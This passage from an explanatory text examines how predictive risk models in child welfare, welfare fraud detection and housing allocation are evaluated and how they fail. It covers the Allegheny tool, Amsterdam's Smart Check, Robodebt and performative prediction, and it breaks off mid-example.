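Here ŝ₀(Xᵢ) is the counterfactual model's prediction for report i, and π̂(Xᵢ) is the estimated probability that staff would screen that report in. The formula starts with a prediction for every report, then corrects the predictions using the screened-out reports, whose Y(0) is known. A screened-out report gets more weight if staff usually investigate reports like it, because it represents the similar reports they did investigate.

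Suppose the model wrongly predicts a 30% re-referral rate for the first group of 100 families, or 30 re-referrals. It predicts six among the 20 screened-out families, but eight occur, so its prediction is two too low. Each of these families had a 20% chance of being screened out, so the error is multiplied by five, giving a correction of ten. The estimate is then 30 + 10 = 40 out of 100, which is right. If the model had correctly predicted 40%, the errors would have cancelled out regardless of the weights. With enough data, the estimate is sound if either the prediction model or the model of staff decisions is right.

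Precision is the average of the expression in curly brackets over the flagged reports. Recall is the total of that expression over the flagged reports divided by its total over all reports.

Coston and colleagues first tried the method on 100,000 simulated cases, for which they knew both potential outcomes. The counterfactual model was better than the ordinary model at predicting risk without treatment, but testing against recorded outcomes made the ordinary model look better. The doubly robust test gave the closest estimate of the models' true performance.

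They then compared the models on more than 30,000 calls to Allegheny's hotline, with re-referral within six months as the outcome. The ordinary model again scored better on the standard test, but the counterfactual model scored better on the doubly robust test, which also showed that the ordinary model underestimated risk for families that staff had investigated.

Nobody knows the true Y(0) for real families, so Coston and colleagues checked whether the scores agreed with social workers' later decisions. The ordinary model rated more cases as high-risk among the screened-out families than among those whose children the agency removed. If staff had used it to screen in half of all reports, roughly the actual rate, they would have screened out nearly half of the cases that led to removal. With the counterfactual model, they would have screened in 73% of those cases. The ordinary model predicted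 removal with an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, and the counterfactual model with an AUC of 0.62. These checks assume that social workers judge risk well, so they still depend on the agency's own decisions.

The choice of outcome also affects conclusions about fairness. Coston and colleagues simulated a model that predicted risk without treatment equally accurately for two groups, one of which was treated more often. They then used a standard method to equalise the model's error rates on recorded outcomes. Measured against Y(0), the rate at which the model underrated people at risk rose from 0.50 in both groups to 0.58 in the group treated more often and 0.64 in the other.

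The method cannot be used with removal, because an agency doesn't remove children without investigating, so screened-out reports provide no information about Y(0). This is why Coston and colleagues used re-referral, the label that Allegheny dropped. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018) describes the removal score as the risk of placement within two years "if the referral is screened-in", which is closer to Y(1). A developer has to choose between a noisy outcome available for every report and a more serious one available only for some. Neither outcome shows how much a service would help a family, which is a different basis for choosing families.

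### Comparing scores with hospital records

Hospital records offer a partly independent check. The AFST's developers linked the county's referrals to records from UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which most children in the county use. *Algorithm sensitive to child injury risk*, an announcement from AUT, the lead developer's university, describes this link as a one-off.

Slides from a webinar held by the American Public Human Services Association (APHSA, 2020) compare children who scored 20 for removal with children who scored 1. Those who scored 20 were 21 times as likely to go to hospital with a self-inflicted injury and 17 times as likely to go after a physical assault, but only 1.4 times as likely to go after an accidental fall. If the score merely identified families who use hospitals a lot, the figure for falls should have been much higher.

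This comparison leaves out everyone between the top and bottom 5%. For the second version of the tool, Vaithianathan and colleagues compared all children on high-risk referrals with all the others. They report odds ratios, in which 1 means no difference between the groups:

| Hospital visit after the referral | All children | Black children | Non-Black children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
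| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The high-risk group had more injuries of every kind, but the differences are much smaller than in the slides. The link with abusive injuries is weaker than the link with injuries in general.

Cancer was a placebo test. Maltreatment doesn't cause it, so the odds ratio should be close to 1. For all children, the result is compatible with no difference. For non-Black children, the odds ratio is 1.68 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 2.43), about as large as their odds ratio for abusive injury. Given this result, Vaithianathan and colleagues' conclusion that the tool identifies only children at risk of abuse-related injuries is too strong. The result for non-Black children may be due to chance, because childhood cancer is rare and the table contains many comparisons. It could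 also mean that the score reflects something else about these families, such as how often they use this hospital.

In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) object that the agency probably intervened in the families it considered high-risk, which could distort the comparison. Help that prevented injuries would make the scores look less accurate than they were. Closer supervision could make them look more accurate if it led caseworkers to send more children to hospital.

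Studies elsewhere found similar patterns. Mathematica's *Using Hospital Data to Predict Child Maltreatment Risk* reports that a comparable model's scores in San Diego had no relationship with medical visits unrelated to maltreatment. *Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment* took a model trained to predict substantiated maltreatment among children born in New Zealand in 2010 and applied it to children born there in 2011. According to the American Academy of Pediatrics' summary, half of the children hospitalised for maltreatment-related injuries and half of those who died from injuries had been in the top 10% for risk at birth. The model scored newborns whether or not anyone had reported them, so hotline screening did not determine who was in the study.

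### What caseworkers write and what they score

Agencies also hold caseworkers' descriptions of families, and researchers have compared these with scores on risk assessment forms. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* examines 2,000 Washington State cases in which caseworkers wrote notes and filled in the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, a form that rates risk factors from 0 to 5. Researchers on an earlier project had turned the notes into numerical ratings.

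The forms and the notes often disagreed, although the same caseworker normally produced both. When the notes described an unsafe home, the form recorded no risk in 31.5% of cases. When they described economic hardship, it recorded no risk in 27.2%. When the notes indicated that a child could protect themselves, the form still showed a moderate or higher risk on that point in 45% of cases. Some of these disagreements have good explanations. For example, a caseworker might record on the form that sexual abuse took place and explain in the notes that the mother had since made the child safe. A model trained only on the forms would not have access to that explanation.

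The study also found that, among the items that raised the form's overall risk rating, "Cooperation with agency" had the largest estimated effect. Caseworkers score this item themselves, so a parent who distrusts the agency may appear more dangerous. Caseworkers also assign the overall rating, so the finding shows how they form their judgements but does not establish which families harm their children.

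Casenotes may not predict outcomes much better than risk assessments do. Moon and colleagues studied 277 families at an agency in the American Midwest and tried to predict whether children would return to their birth parents. Their best model using risk assessments identified 16.7% of the cases in which children did not return. A model using topics from the casenotes identified 35.7%, so it still missed most of them. Moon and colleagues conclude that agencies should move away from predictive algorithms and use notes to understand how cases develop.

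The test was too small to support such a broad conclusion. The published error rates imply that the first model found one of six such cases and the second found five of 14. The outcome the models predicted was also a decision by caseworkers and courts, so the study has the same weakness it criticises in other models.

### The dispute over removal

Critics argue that a model trained on removals learns how the agency behaves. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research on how the child welfare system watches some families more closely than others and subjects them to arbitrary decisions, which then become part of tools such as the AFST. Predicting removal also differs from what a screener has to decide. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) cites interviews in which Allegheny's screeners relied more on their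 understanding of a family's situation than on the predicted risk of removal.

Vaithianathan and colleagues accept as valid the concern that the model predicts the system's response instead of danger to the child. They chose removal as the outcome to predict because true rates of maltreatment are very difficult, perhaps impossible, to establish, and because only serious safety problems should lead a judge to order it. *Better Together?* (2025), a randomised trial of a related tool, also tracked hospital injuries and likewise treats removal as a sign of high risk. Investigators never see the score, but a high score can still contribute indirectly to a removal by leading to the investigation that must precede it.

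The hospital evidence makes it unlikely that removal reflects only the agency's conduct. If it did, high scores should not be associated with so many more assaults and so few more falls. But the records may still overstate danger for some groups. The odds ratio for abusive injury was 1.23 for Black children and 1.60 for other children. This gap would be expected if some Black families had high scores because the agency had investigated them more often, but differences in how families use hospitals could also produce it.

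Injury records are also a poor measure of neglect. The boy in the teacher's report could go hungry for years without appearing in the hospital's injury data.

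## Changes in people, data and behaviour after testing

Developers test a model on past cases and staff use it on new ones, so its accuracy can fall in practice even if its label captures every case of neglect. Statisticians call a difference between the past and new cases "distribution shift". Information may reach the model late, incomplete or in a different form. The agency may serve different people, or the same facts about a family may come to indicate a different level of risk. People may also change what they do because the tool exists. An agency that notices a fall in accuracy needs to know which of these changes caused it, because repairing a data feed won't correct errors caused by a change in clients.

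### What the database holds at the time of the call

Developers build models from records that staff have had years to complete. Douglas County, a suburb of Denver, began using a tool related to Allegheny's in February 2019. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) describes how the tool's live data could be incomplete. A caller may not mention every adult in the household, and an investigator may add the missing ones weeks later. The archived referral then includes those adults and their histories, but the model had no access to them on the day of the call. The county's system also linked people to their past records only if their names, Social Security number and date of birth all matched, so a missing birth date could make a mother with a long history appear to have none.

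Developers can use time stamps to discard anything staff entered after the call, but Vaithianathan and colleagues still consider it necessary to retest accuracy on live data. Allegheny had a fault of this kind when its system used incorrect inputs to calculate some of the scores that screeners saw.

A database can also change as it gets older. Oregon's child welfare system went live in August 2011, so it held a year and a half of earlier records for a report made in February 2013 and five and a half years for one made in February 2017. A model that counted all past reports would rate the later families as riskier partly because the system had been running for longer. Oregon's Department of Human Services avoided this in its screening tool by counting only reports from the previous 18 months for every family.

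Douglas County's developers set up automatic checks for such changes. For each of the model's 460 inputs, software tracks the average over the past 100 days and raises an alert if, for 30 days, that average stays more than three standard deviations from its level in the research data. These checks can miss serious errors. If half the people in the data are male and someone swaps the codes for male and female, every person's sex is recorded wrongly but the average is still 50%.

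### Covariate shift and concept shift

As before, X is the information about a case and Y is the outcome. P_test describes the test cases, and P_live describes the cases staff see when they use the model.

- **Covariate shift:** P_test(X) ≠ P_live(X), but P_test(Y | X) = P_live(Y | X). The mix of clients changes, while the risk for any given kind of client stays the same.
- **Concept shift:** P_test(Y | X) ≠ P_live(Y | X). Clients with the same recorded information now have a different risk.

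Suppose an agency's model flags every family with a long history of reports. Harm follows in 40% of these families and 5% of the others. In the test data, half the families have a long history. In a second county only a tenth do, but the two risks are the same. Precision is 40% in both places. Recall falls from 89% to 47%, because more than half of the harm in the second county occurs in families with little history, and the AUC falls from 0.75 to 0.70. Both measures fall even though the model is as accurate for each kind of family as it was before. Real models may also have learned little about kinds of family that were rare in the original data.

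Suppose instead that the first county opens a good family support service and the risk for families with a long history drops to 15%. This change is an example of concept shift. The model's estimate for these families is now too high, and precision falls to 15%.

Changes in agency practice can cause concept shift even if families don't change. Oregon's screeners assigned 43% of 67,466 reports for investigation in 2012 and 51% of 85,974 in 2018, so the number of investigations rose by about half. If the extra investigations went to less worrying reports, a previous investigation became a weaker sign of danger. A model trained on the earlier years would then give previous investigations too much weight.

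### How quickly models age

The clearest measurements of how models lose accuracy with age come from poverty targeting. Many poorer countries use a "proxy means test", a formula that estimates whether a household is poor from a few facts such as its roof material and possessions. *Moving Targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, 2023) used national surveys from six countries and found that the accuracy of these formulas fell by between one and two percentage points a year. Governments typically wait five to eight years before updating them. Part of the loss came from changes in the link between possessions and poverty, which made the formula less accurate, and part came from out-of-date information about households. New interviews would update the household information but would not correct the formula.

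Child welfare has no comparable series of measurements. Douglas County's developers planned to compare the model's live AUC with its research AUC every quarter, but the research figure is based on removals within 24 months and the live figure on removals up to the day of the calculation. Vaithianathan and colleagues treat a downward trend as a warning sign, but their report, from the tool's first year, gives no live results. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency's system, finds that evidence on how deployed public-sector systems behave is limited in general.

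### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a welfare model more thoroughly than most agencies do and corrected a bias it found, but the correction failed in live use. In the city's existing process, a caseworker checks each benefit application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, reports that more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first check. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those cases.

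The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 items, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file, but not gender, nationality or age. The model labelled an application "investigation-worthy" if it scored above 0.56.

The training cases were very different from ordinary applications because someone had already found them suspicious. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that more than half of them were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people on benefits. Precision, the share of a model's flags that are correct, falls sharply when fewer applications need investigating. If half of all applications needed investigating, a model that flagged 70% of those and 30% of the rest would be correct in 70% of its flags. If only 7% needed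 investigating, the same model would be correct in 15% of its flags and would flag about a third of all applicants.

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city had decided to judge fairness by the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch nationality, compared with 13.7% of Dutch nationals. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

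Dutch nationals fared worse on another measure. Among the people the model flagged, it was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch nationals and 33.3% of the others. Both results can be true because staff judged a larger share of the non-Dutch applications to need investigation, about 60% against 47% on these figures. When the share that needs investigation differs between groups, an adjustment that improves one measure tends to worsen another. The city chose its measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

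The data scientists then reweighted the training data. Among applications that had needed investigating, they gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western nationals. Among those that hadn't, they did the opposite. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the data, and the gap between the two groups almost disappeared when the retrained model was run on past applications. The gap for men stayed about the same, and the gap grew for full-time parents, whom the reweighting was not meant to protect.

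Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In its *Researchworthiness* entry in the public Algorithm Register, the city stated that the model was better than staff at choosing applications to investigate and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

In a live pilot in the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model. The table shows which group each process wrongly flagged more often.

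| Comparison | Caseworkers | Original model, past applications | Reweighted model, past applications | Reweighted model, live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch and non-Dutch nationals | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Almost equal | Dutch |
| Women and men | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |
| Parents and others | City did not check | Full-time parents | Full-time parents, by more | Applicants with children |

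The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess of flags to a threshold that was too low, which is to be expected when a model is trained on cases where suspicion was so common. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The reweighting suited the applicants of 2021 and 2022, and may have overcorrected for those of 2023. Chance may also have contributed. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, the difference would be 26 people, which could be due to chance. We can't tell from the published comparisons whether the cause was overcorrection, chance or both, and the pilot was also too small to show that the model was fair.

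Staff also decided which flags counted as wrong. According to the Algorithm Register, an enforcement worker checked each flagged application before any full investigation, and other staff could still refer an application the model had passed. Published accounts differ on whether caseworkers also assessed the same applications independently. The Pulitzer Center article describes a parallel human review, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old process, leaving the city with nothing to compare it to. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the comparison with caseworkers relies on their performance in an earlier period, with different applicants.

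The audit also has limits. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the journalists' tests and sent back totals. The city could not exactly reproduce its original split of the data into training and test cases.

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that the pilot was over. He later said it would have been very difficult for him to justify continuing with an algorithm that contained "enormous bias". The project's manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not say definitively that the model wasn't discriminating. His team wanted about another year to improve it.

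According to a page on the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, however, the pilot did well on its chosen metrics and ended because of the council's concerns. The audit's figures contradict the claim that it did well. The explanation for why it ended is plausible, since opposition had begun long before the results came in. In March 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory group that includes people on benefits, called for an end to the project. It argued that checking everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

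Amsterdam estimated that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose decisions it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

### Taking the Allegheny design elsewhere

When another agency adopts a model, the clients, records and procedures can all change at once. Douglas County and Oregon both started from Allegheny's design but trained new models on local data instead of reusing Allegheny's weights.

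| | Allegheny, second version | Douglas County | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome predicted | Removal within two years | Removal within two years | Removal within two years if investigated; new investigation if screened out |
| Records used | Child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health, births | Child welfare and public benefits | Child welfare only |
| Score | 1 to 20 | 1 to 20 | 1 to 4 for each outcome |
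| When staff see it | While screening the call | The next day, after the team has reached a decision | About nine seconds after they submit the report |
| Race | Not an input | Not an input | An input, with different cut-offs for each group |

Douglas County kept the outcome that Allegheny's model predicts, its 20-point scale and its rule that investigators never see the score. It also relied on Allegheny's ethics report instead of commissioning its own. But it had no combined database of health and jail records, and the state's system matched new referrals to old records only overnight. The score therefore arrived a day late and could not inform urgent decisions.

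Douglas County also differs from the places that supplied most of the model's data. The developers trained the model on 221,519 child-referrals from the Denver area and neighbouring Larimer County. Douglas County had a median household income of $109,292 and a poverty rate of 3.7%, the lowest in Colorado. The developers set the boundaries between scores for the whole region, so Douglas County has more low scores than it would if each of the 20 scores covered an equal share of the county's scores. A child with a score of 20 is in the top 5% for the region, but less than 5% of scores in the county are that high.

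Regional results can also hide differences between groups. The developers found that children who scored above 16 were 3.9 times as likely as others to have a later case involving a death or near-death. The ratio was 5.63 for Hispanic children and 1.40 for Black children. The numbers were small and the confidence intervals overlapped, but Vaithianathan and colleagues recommend telling screeners that the score's relationship to severe harm varies by racial group.

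Oregon DHS kept both outcomes from Allegheny's original design, although Allegheny had stopped predicting new referrals by the time Oregon described its tool in November 2019. Oregon defined that outcome somewhat more strictly, counting a new report only if staff assigned it for investigation.

Oregon differed most from Allegheny in how it handled race. Its developers argued that leaving race out would not remove bias, because other inputs, such as the number of past reports, can stand in for it. So they set a cut-off for each racial and ethnic group to bring the groups' error rates closer together. Before the change, the removal model wrongly rated 34% of children in one group as high-risk and 15% in another. Afterwards, the highest and lowest rates were 27% and 20%. Overall accuracy fell from 81% to 79%. False alarms rose from 17% to 21% across all groups, and the share of removals the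 model missed fell from 33% to 29%.

All these figures come from past reports. Amsterdam's experience gives reason to doubt that error rates balanced on old cases will stay balanced on new ones, particularly when the cut-offs are fixed. The Associated Press reported in June 2022 that Oregon would stop using the tool.

Some models transfer well. Liu and colleagues cite one hospital's sepsis warning system that also performed well at another location, unlike the widely sold Epic model. Statistical methods can adjust a test result for a known difference in population, but they can't supply information that the new agency doesn't collect.

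### Answers that change because of the score

Colombia scores households for poverty to decide who qualifies for subsidised health care and other programmes. Interviewers ask about things like housing and education, and households that score below a cut-off are eligible. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found signs that some local politicians at first timed the interviews around elections. When local officials later obtained the scoring formula, the number of households just below the cut-off suddenly became much larger than the number just above it. The difference was larger where elections for mayor were more competitive.

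Poverty would not naturally bunch so sharply at an administrative line. The timing and the link with elections suggest that officials were altering records, although households may also have given false answers. In either case, use of the tool had caused concept shift, because the recorded information changed while the family's true poverty did not, so the same answers no longer indicated the same level of need.

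Oregon DHS identified a risk that screeners would alter what they entered to get the score they wanted. It planned to hide the score until they had finished entering data and to monitor whether their entries changed. A model built mainly on old records is harder to manipulate than one built on an interview, but the screener still enters the details of the current report.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave a general account of such effects in *Performative Prediction*. They write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises when an agency uses that model. In ordinary machine learning, the distribution is the same whichever model the developer chooses. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's error on a case Z, they call a model θ_S "performatively stable" if

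θ_S minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over all θ, where Z is drawn from D(θ_S).

A stable model is the best one for the data that its own use produces, so an agency that retrained it on those data would get the same model back. A "performatively optimal" model instead minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] where Z is drawn from D(θ), so the minimisation accounts for how the data would change under a different model.

Suppose a model gives one prediction, θ, for a group of similar families, 40% of whom would be reported again if nobody helped them. The agency offers more help when the predicted risk is higher, so the actual re-report rate is 0.40 − 0.6θ. If the model predicts 40%, the agency helps many families and only 16% are reported again. The developers retrain the model, which now predicts 16%. The agency cuts back its help, and the rate rises to 30.4%. After the next retraining, it falls to 21.8%. The swings get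 smaller until the prediction and the actual rate meet at the stable point, 25%.

Retraining doesn't always settle on a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it will if the data respond weakly enough to the model. The condition is ε < γ/β, where ε limits how far the data move when θ changes, γ measures how sharply the error curves around its minimum, and β limits how quickly the slope of the error changes. With squared error, γ and β are both 2 in this example and ε is 0.6, so the condition holds.

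A model that always predicted 32% would have a slightly lower squared error than the stable model, even though only 21% of families would be reported again. The overestimate would bring families more help, so fewer would be reported, and a rarer event is easier to predict. A prediction of 60% would be better for families than either model because it would bring the rate down to 4%, but it would be very inaccurate.

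### When a useful warning looks like a mistake

The first prediction in this example, 40%, was correct for what would happen without help. But an agency that checked it a year later would find a rate of 16%. The agency might conclude that the model exaggerates risk and lower the scores, as the retraining did.

When the predicted outcome is removal, the error can be in the opposite direction. A removal must follow an investigation, and a high score can lead to one, so some high-scoring cases may end in removal partly because staff saw the score. The model's precision would then rise even though it was no better at recognising danger.

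A change in live accuracy can't by itself show whether a model has become outdated, whether its warnings are helping staff prevent harm, or whether its predictions are helping to cause the outcomes they forecast. To tell these apart, an agency needs to know what happens to similar families when staff don't see the score. From the start of Douglas County's trial, an administrator used a randomiser each morning to decide which screening teams would see the scores that day.

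## Legal rules and referral pathways

State law limits what a screening team in Douglas County can do about a family, whether or not the team sees the model's score. A score can influence a decision only where the law leaves staff a choice. Even then, the people staff choose to help must get through further steps, each with its own rules, before any service begins.

### The legal question and the score

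In the large western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, state law and guidelines direct screening teams to consider whether the reported child is at imminent risk of serious abuse or neglect. The score instead predicts removal from home within two years. It draws mainly on the household's history with child welfare and deliberately leaves out the current report. The tool in the Colorado trial that *Better Together?* describes also relies on past child welfare records.

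Suppose such a team receives two reports. In the first, a neighbour complains that a ten-year-old plays football in the street until dark. The family has a long history of reports and scores 19. What the neighbour describes would not be abuse or neglect even if true, so the team has no lawful basis to investigate. In the second, a nurse reports that a girl has described being sexually abused at home. Nobody has reported this family before, and it scores 2. The state requires a formal investigation of sexual abuse allegations. Both scores may be sound predictions from the families' histories, but a team that followed them would break the rules in both cases by investigating the first family and not the second.

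State rules also determine which reports the team discusses. A report qualifies if, for example, a child in the home is under six or has a disability, an adult has a relevant criminal record, or agencies in the state have screened out at least two reports about the family in the past 12 months. About a quarter of hotline calls meet none of the conditions, and a supervisor decides those with a colleague. Some of the conditions concern past reports, so the families that teams discuss probably have longer histories than the rest. A score based on history may therefore distinguish among these families less well than among all reported families.

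*Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) uses the term "mismatched objectives" for a tool that predicts something other than what its users have to decide. This is one of 11 problems the paper lists, based on fieldwork in an English programme to prevent falls, 22 earlier studies and workshops with 15 practitioners. Another is "decision point disconnect", in which the output doesn't reach staff when they make the decision. Douglas County's overnight score is an example.

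Haim and Vaithianathan report that a policy of following the score would have predicted removals better than the teams' decisions did. The comparison is a little unfair to the teams, who had to apply a legal test to the current allegation and weren't trying to forecast removals. Haim and Vaithianathan reply in part that a removal follows a fuller inquiry into the facts and the law, so a model trained on removals may partly reflect the legal standard. This is plausible on average, but it doesn't help with the football complaint or the nurse's report, where the allegation determines the decision. They accept that a tool with no access to the allegation gives an agency no legal criterion to act on, and suggest that agencies could presume that high-scoring reports warrant investigation unless the team gives reasons why they don't.

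The law can also restrict the score's inputs. Pennsylvania requires agencies to delete old child welfare reports, and the Allegheny tool can't use deleted reports. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, unfounded reports are deleted after one year and 120 days, while founded ones can stay on file for five years and 120 days or until the child turns 23. Two families with the same past can therefore have different scores because of when their records were deleted.

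### Robodebt: when a calculation replaces the legal test

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic with no predictive model, and its central calculation conflicted with the law. Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared benefit records with annual earnings from the tax office to find people it might have overpaid. Entitlement to the main working-age benefits legally depended on income in each fortnight. But the scheme often averaged a person's annual earnings and treated the result as their income for every fortnight. If the person couldn't explain the discrepancy or didn't reply, the agency could raise a debt based on that average.

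In a simplified example, the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, and a claimant loses 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. Two people each work 13 fortnights of the year at A$2,000 a fortnight, earning A$26,000. Both receive the full benefit for 13 fortnights, but the first claims only while out of work, while the second claims while working and doesn't report the wages.

| | Claims while out of work | Claims while working |
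|---|---|---|
| Actual income in each benefit fortnight | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Correct benefit per fortnight | A$600 | A$0 |
| True overpayment over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$7,800 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit implied by the average | A$175 | A$175 |
| Overpayment implied by the average | A$5,525 | A$5,525 |

The calculation gives both people the same debt, and both debts are wrong. It would be right for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight, but people who move on and off benefits often have irregular work. The annual figure doesn't contain the information the law requires, so better arithmetic could not have recovered it.

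In November 2019 the Australian government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had raised against a former student, Deanna Amato, was invalid. When the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy said the government had unlawfully raised about A$1.76 billion in debts against some 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that government lawyers had advised as early as 2014 that this use of income averaging did not fit the legislation.

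The agency could lawfully have used the same data match to choose which records to check, since an unusual annual figure is a reason to ask for payslips or contact an employer. Its use of the match became unlawful when it treated the average as proof and left people to disprove it, sometimes years after they had thrown their payslips away.

### Allegheny's default rules

Allegheny's call screeners and supervisors can choose whether to screen in general protective reports, and the county uses default rules to influence that choice. The first version of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool labelled the highest removal scores "mandatory screen-ins". The county set the threshold to capture as many children as possible who were at heightened risk of fatal or near-fatal injury from abuse. Supervisors could still override the default. They followed it in 61% of cases between December 2016 and November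 2018, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

According to the county's figures, under the first version staff screened in 47% of reports in the next category down, 31% of those with low scores and 23% of those with no score. The difference between 47% and 61% doesn't measure the default's effect, because reports with the highest scores probably also gave staff more cause for concern.

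The second version made overriding slightly harder by requiring the supervisor to write a justification before screening out a report under the high-risk protocol, according to Vaithianathan and colleagues. The county later added a default for low scores. At first it applied only if the household's highest score was below 11 and every child was at least 12 years old. It covered 4% of referrals, while 72% came with no recommendation. By 2024 the county had extended the default to scores of up to 12 and children as young as seven.

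The hungry boy in the teacher's report has a five-year-old sister, so the age rule would exclude the report from the low-risk protocol even if both children scored 1.

In 2023 Marissa Gerchick and colleagues published *The Devil is in the Details*, an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) audit of choices like these. The ACLU is a civil rights organisation that has criticised predictive tools in child welfare. The auditors obtained the model's weights and nearly the same dataset its developers had used, covering referrals from 2010 to 2014.

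In a hypothetical family, children aged 5, 10 and 15 have risk scores of 5, 10 and 18, respectively. The call is about the five-year-old. Only the highest score counts, so the screener sees the high-risk label and the default is to investigate, even though the child in the report has a low score.

Giving each household the score of its highest-scoring child raises household scores. A score of 18 or more puts a child in the top 15%. If the scores of three siblings were unrelated, the chance that at least one reached 18 would be 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%. Siblings share much of their family history, so the real increase is smaller, but scores of 18 or more are still more common among households than among children. When the auditors applied the county's rule to the data, 33% of Black households fell under the high-risk protocol, compared with 20% of other households. Black households scored higher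 partly because they had more children, but they also scored higher than other households of the same size.

There is a good argument for using the highest child's score in a household. County policy, which predates the tool, requires staff to consider every child in a report, and serious danger to one child is reason enough to visit. But a screener who sees only the label can't tell that it belongs to a 15-year-old whom the caller never mentioned. Showing each child's score would fix this without hiding the danger. The developers also tested accuracy child by child, while staff receive one result per household. When the ACLU auditors tested the tool in ways closer to its actual use, they sometimes found a lower AUC, more false alarms and larger racial differences.

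The auditors also examined which records the model used. In 27% of Black households, at least one person had a juvenile probation record, compared with 9% of other households. When the auditors retrained the model without juvenile probation data, its AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737, but the share of families with such a record who were labelled high-risk fell by more than 10%. Records of behavioural health treatment could raise the score of an otherwise identical person by up to three points. The county could have left out either source with almost no loss of overall accuracy. Some of these inputs record whether a person has ever been in jail or on juvenile probation, so they never lapse, unlike the child welfare reports that are deleted under Pennsylvania law.

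The audit is better evidence of who receives the label than of who is investigated, because supervisors override so many defaults. *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) summarises an evaluation that found racial gaps in investigation narrowed after the tool was introduced. This doesn't refute the audit, since the gaps might have narrowed further under a different household rule.

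### Coordinated entry: from assessment to a front door

In child protection, one agency decides whether to investigate, but a homeless person usually depends on several agencies. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development requires communities that receive its main homelessness grants to run "coordinated entry", a shared system for assessing people and referring them to housing. It replaced separate applications to each provider. The referral pathway is the sequence of steps and gatekeepers between the first assessment and a home.

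Denise, a hypothetical 52-year-old, has slept in her car for eight months. An outreach worker asks her a set of questions about her health, safety and housing history. Denise doesn't know the worker and leaves out a recent stay in a psychiatric hospital. Her answers produce a score that puts her near the top of the community's list.

The first vacancy is in a building for veterans, and Denise never served. The second is reserved for people who meet the federal definition of chronic homelessness, which requires a disability and at least 12 months without a home. She is four months short. Both flats go to people with lower scores. The third vacancy suits her, but the coordinator has to find her, and her phone has been cut off. When the referral reaches the housing provider, its staff ask for identity documents and check her record. If they accept her, she still needs a deposit and a flat that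 passes inspection before she can move in.

In real systems, too, placement depends on more than the score. The Markup's *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing Gives Unhoused Black and Latino People* (2023) reports that a new building in Los Angeles may take only veterans over 55, or only people with a particular medical condition. Case managers can also press for a client whose score seems too low. For any one vacancy, only the order of the people who qualify for it matters. A model that ranks the whole list well may do little to distinguish among the few people who meet one building's rules.

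*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares strict ranking, which serves the highest group first, with giving each group a fixed share of places. Under strict ranking, everyone above the group where places run out gets a place, and everyone below it gets none. If B places are available, A people rank above that group and the group has n members, each member's chance of a place is (B − A)/n.

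Suppose there are 35 places for 100 people, and the alternative policy reserves 50%, 30% and 20% of places for the three groups. The table shows each person's chance of a place and what happens if ten more people join the high-priority group.

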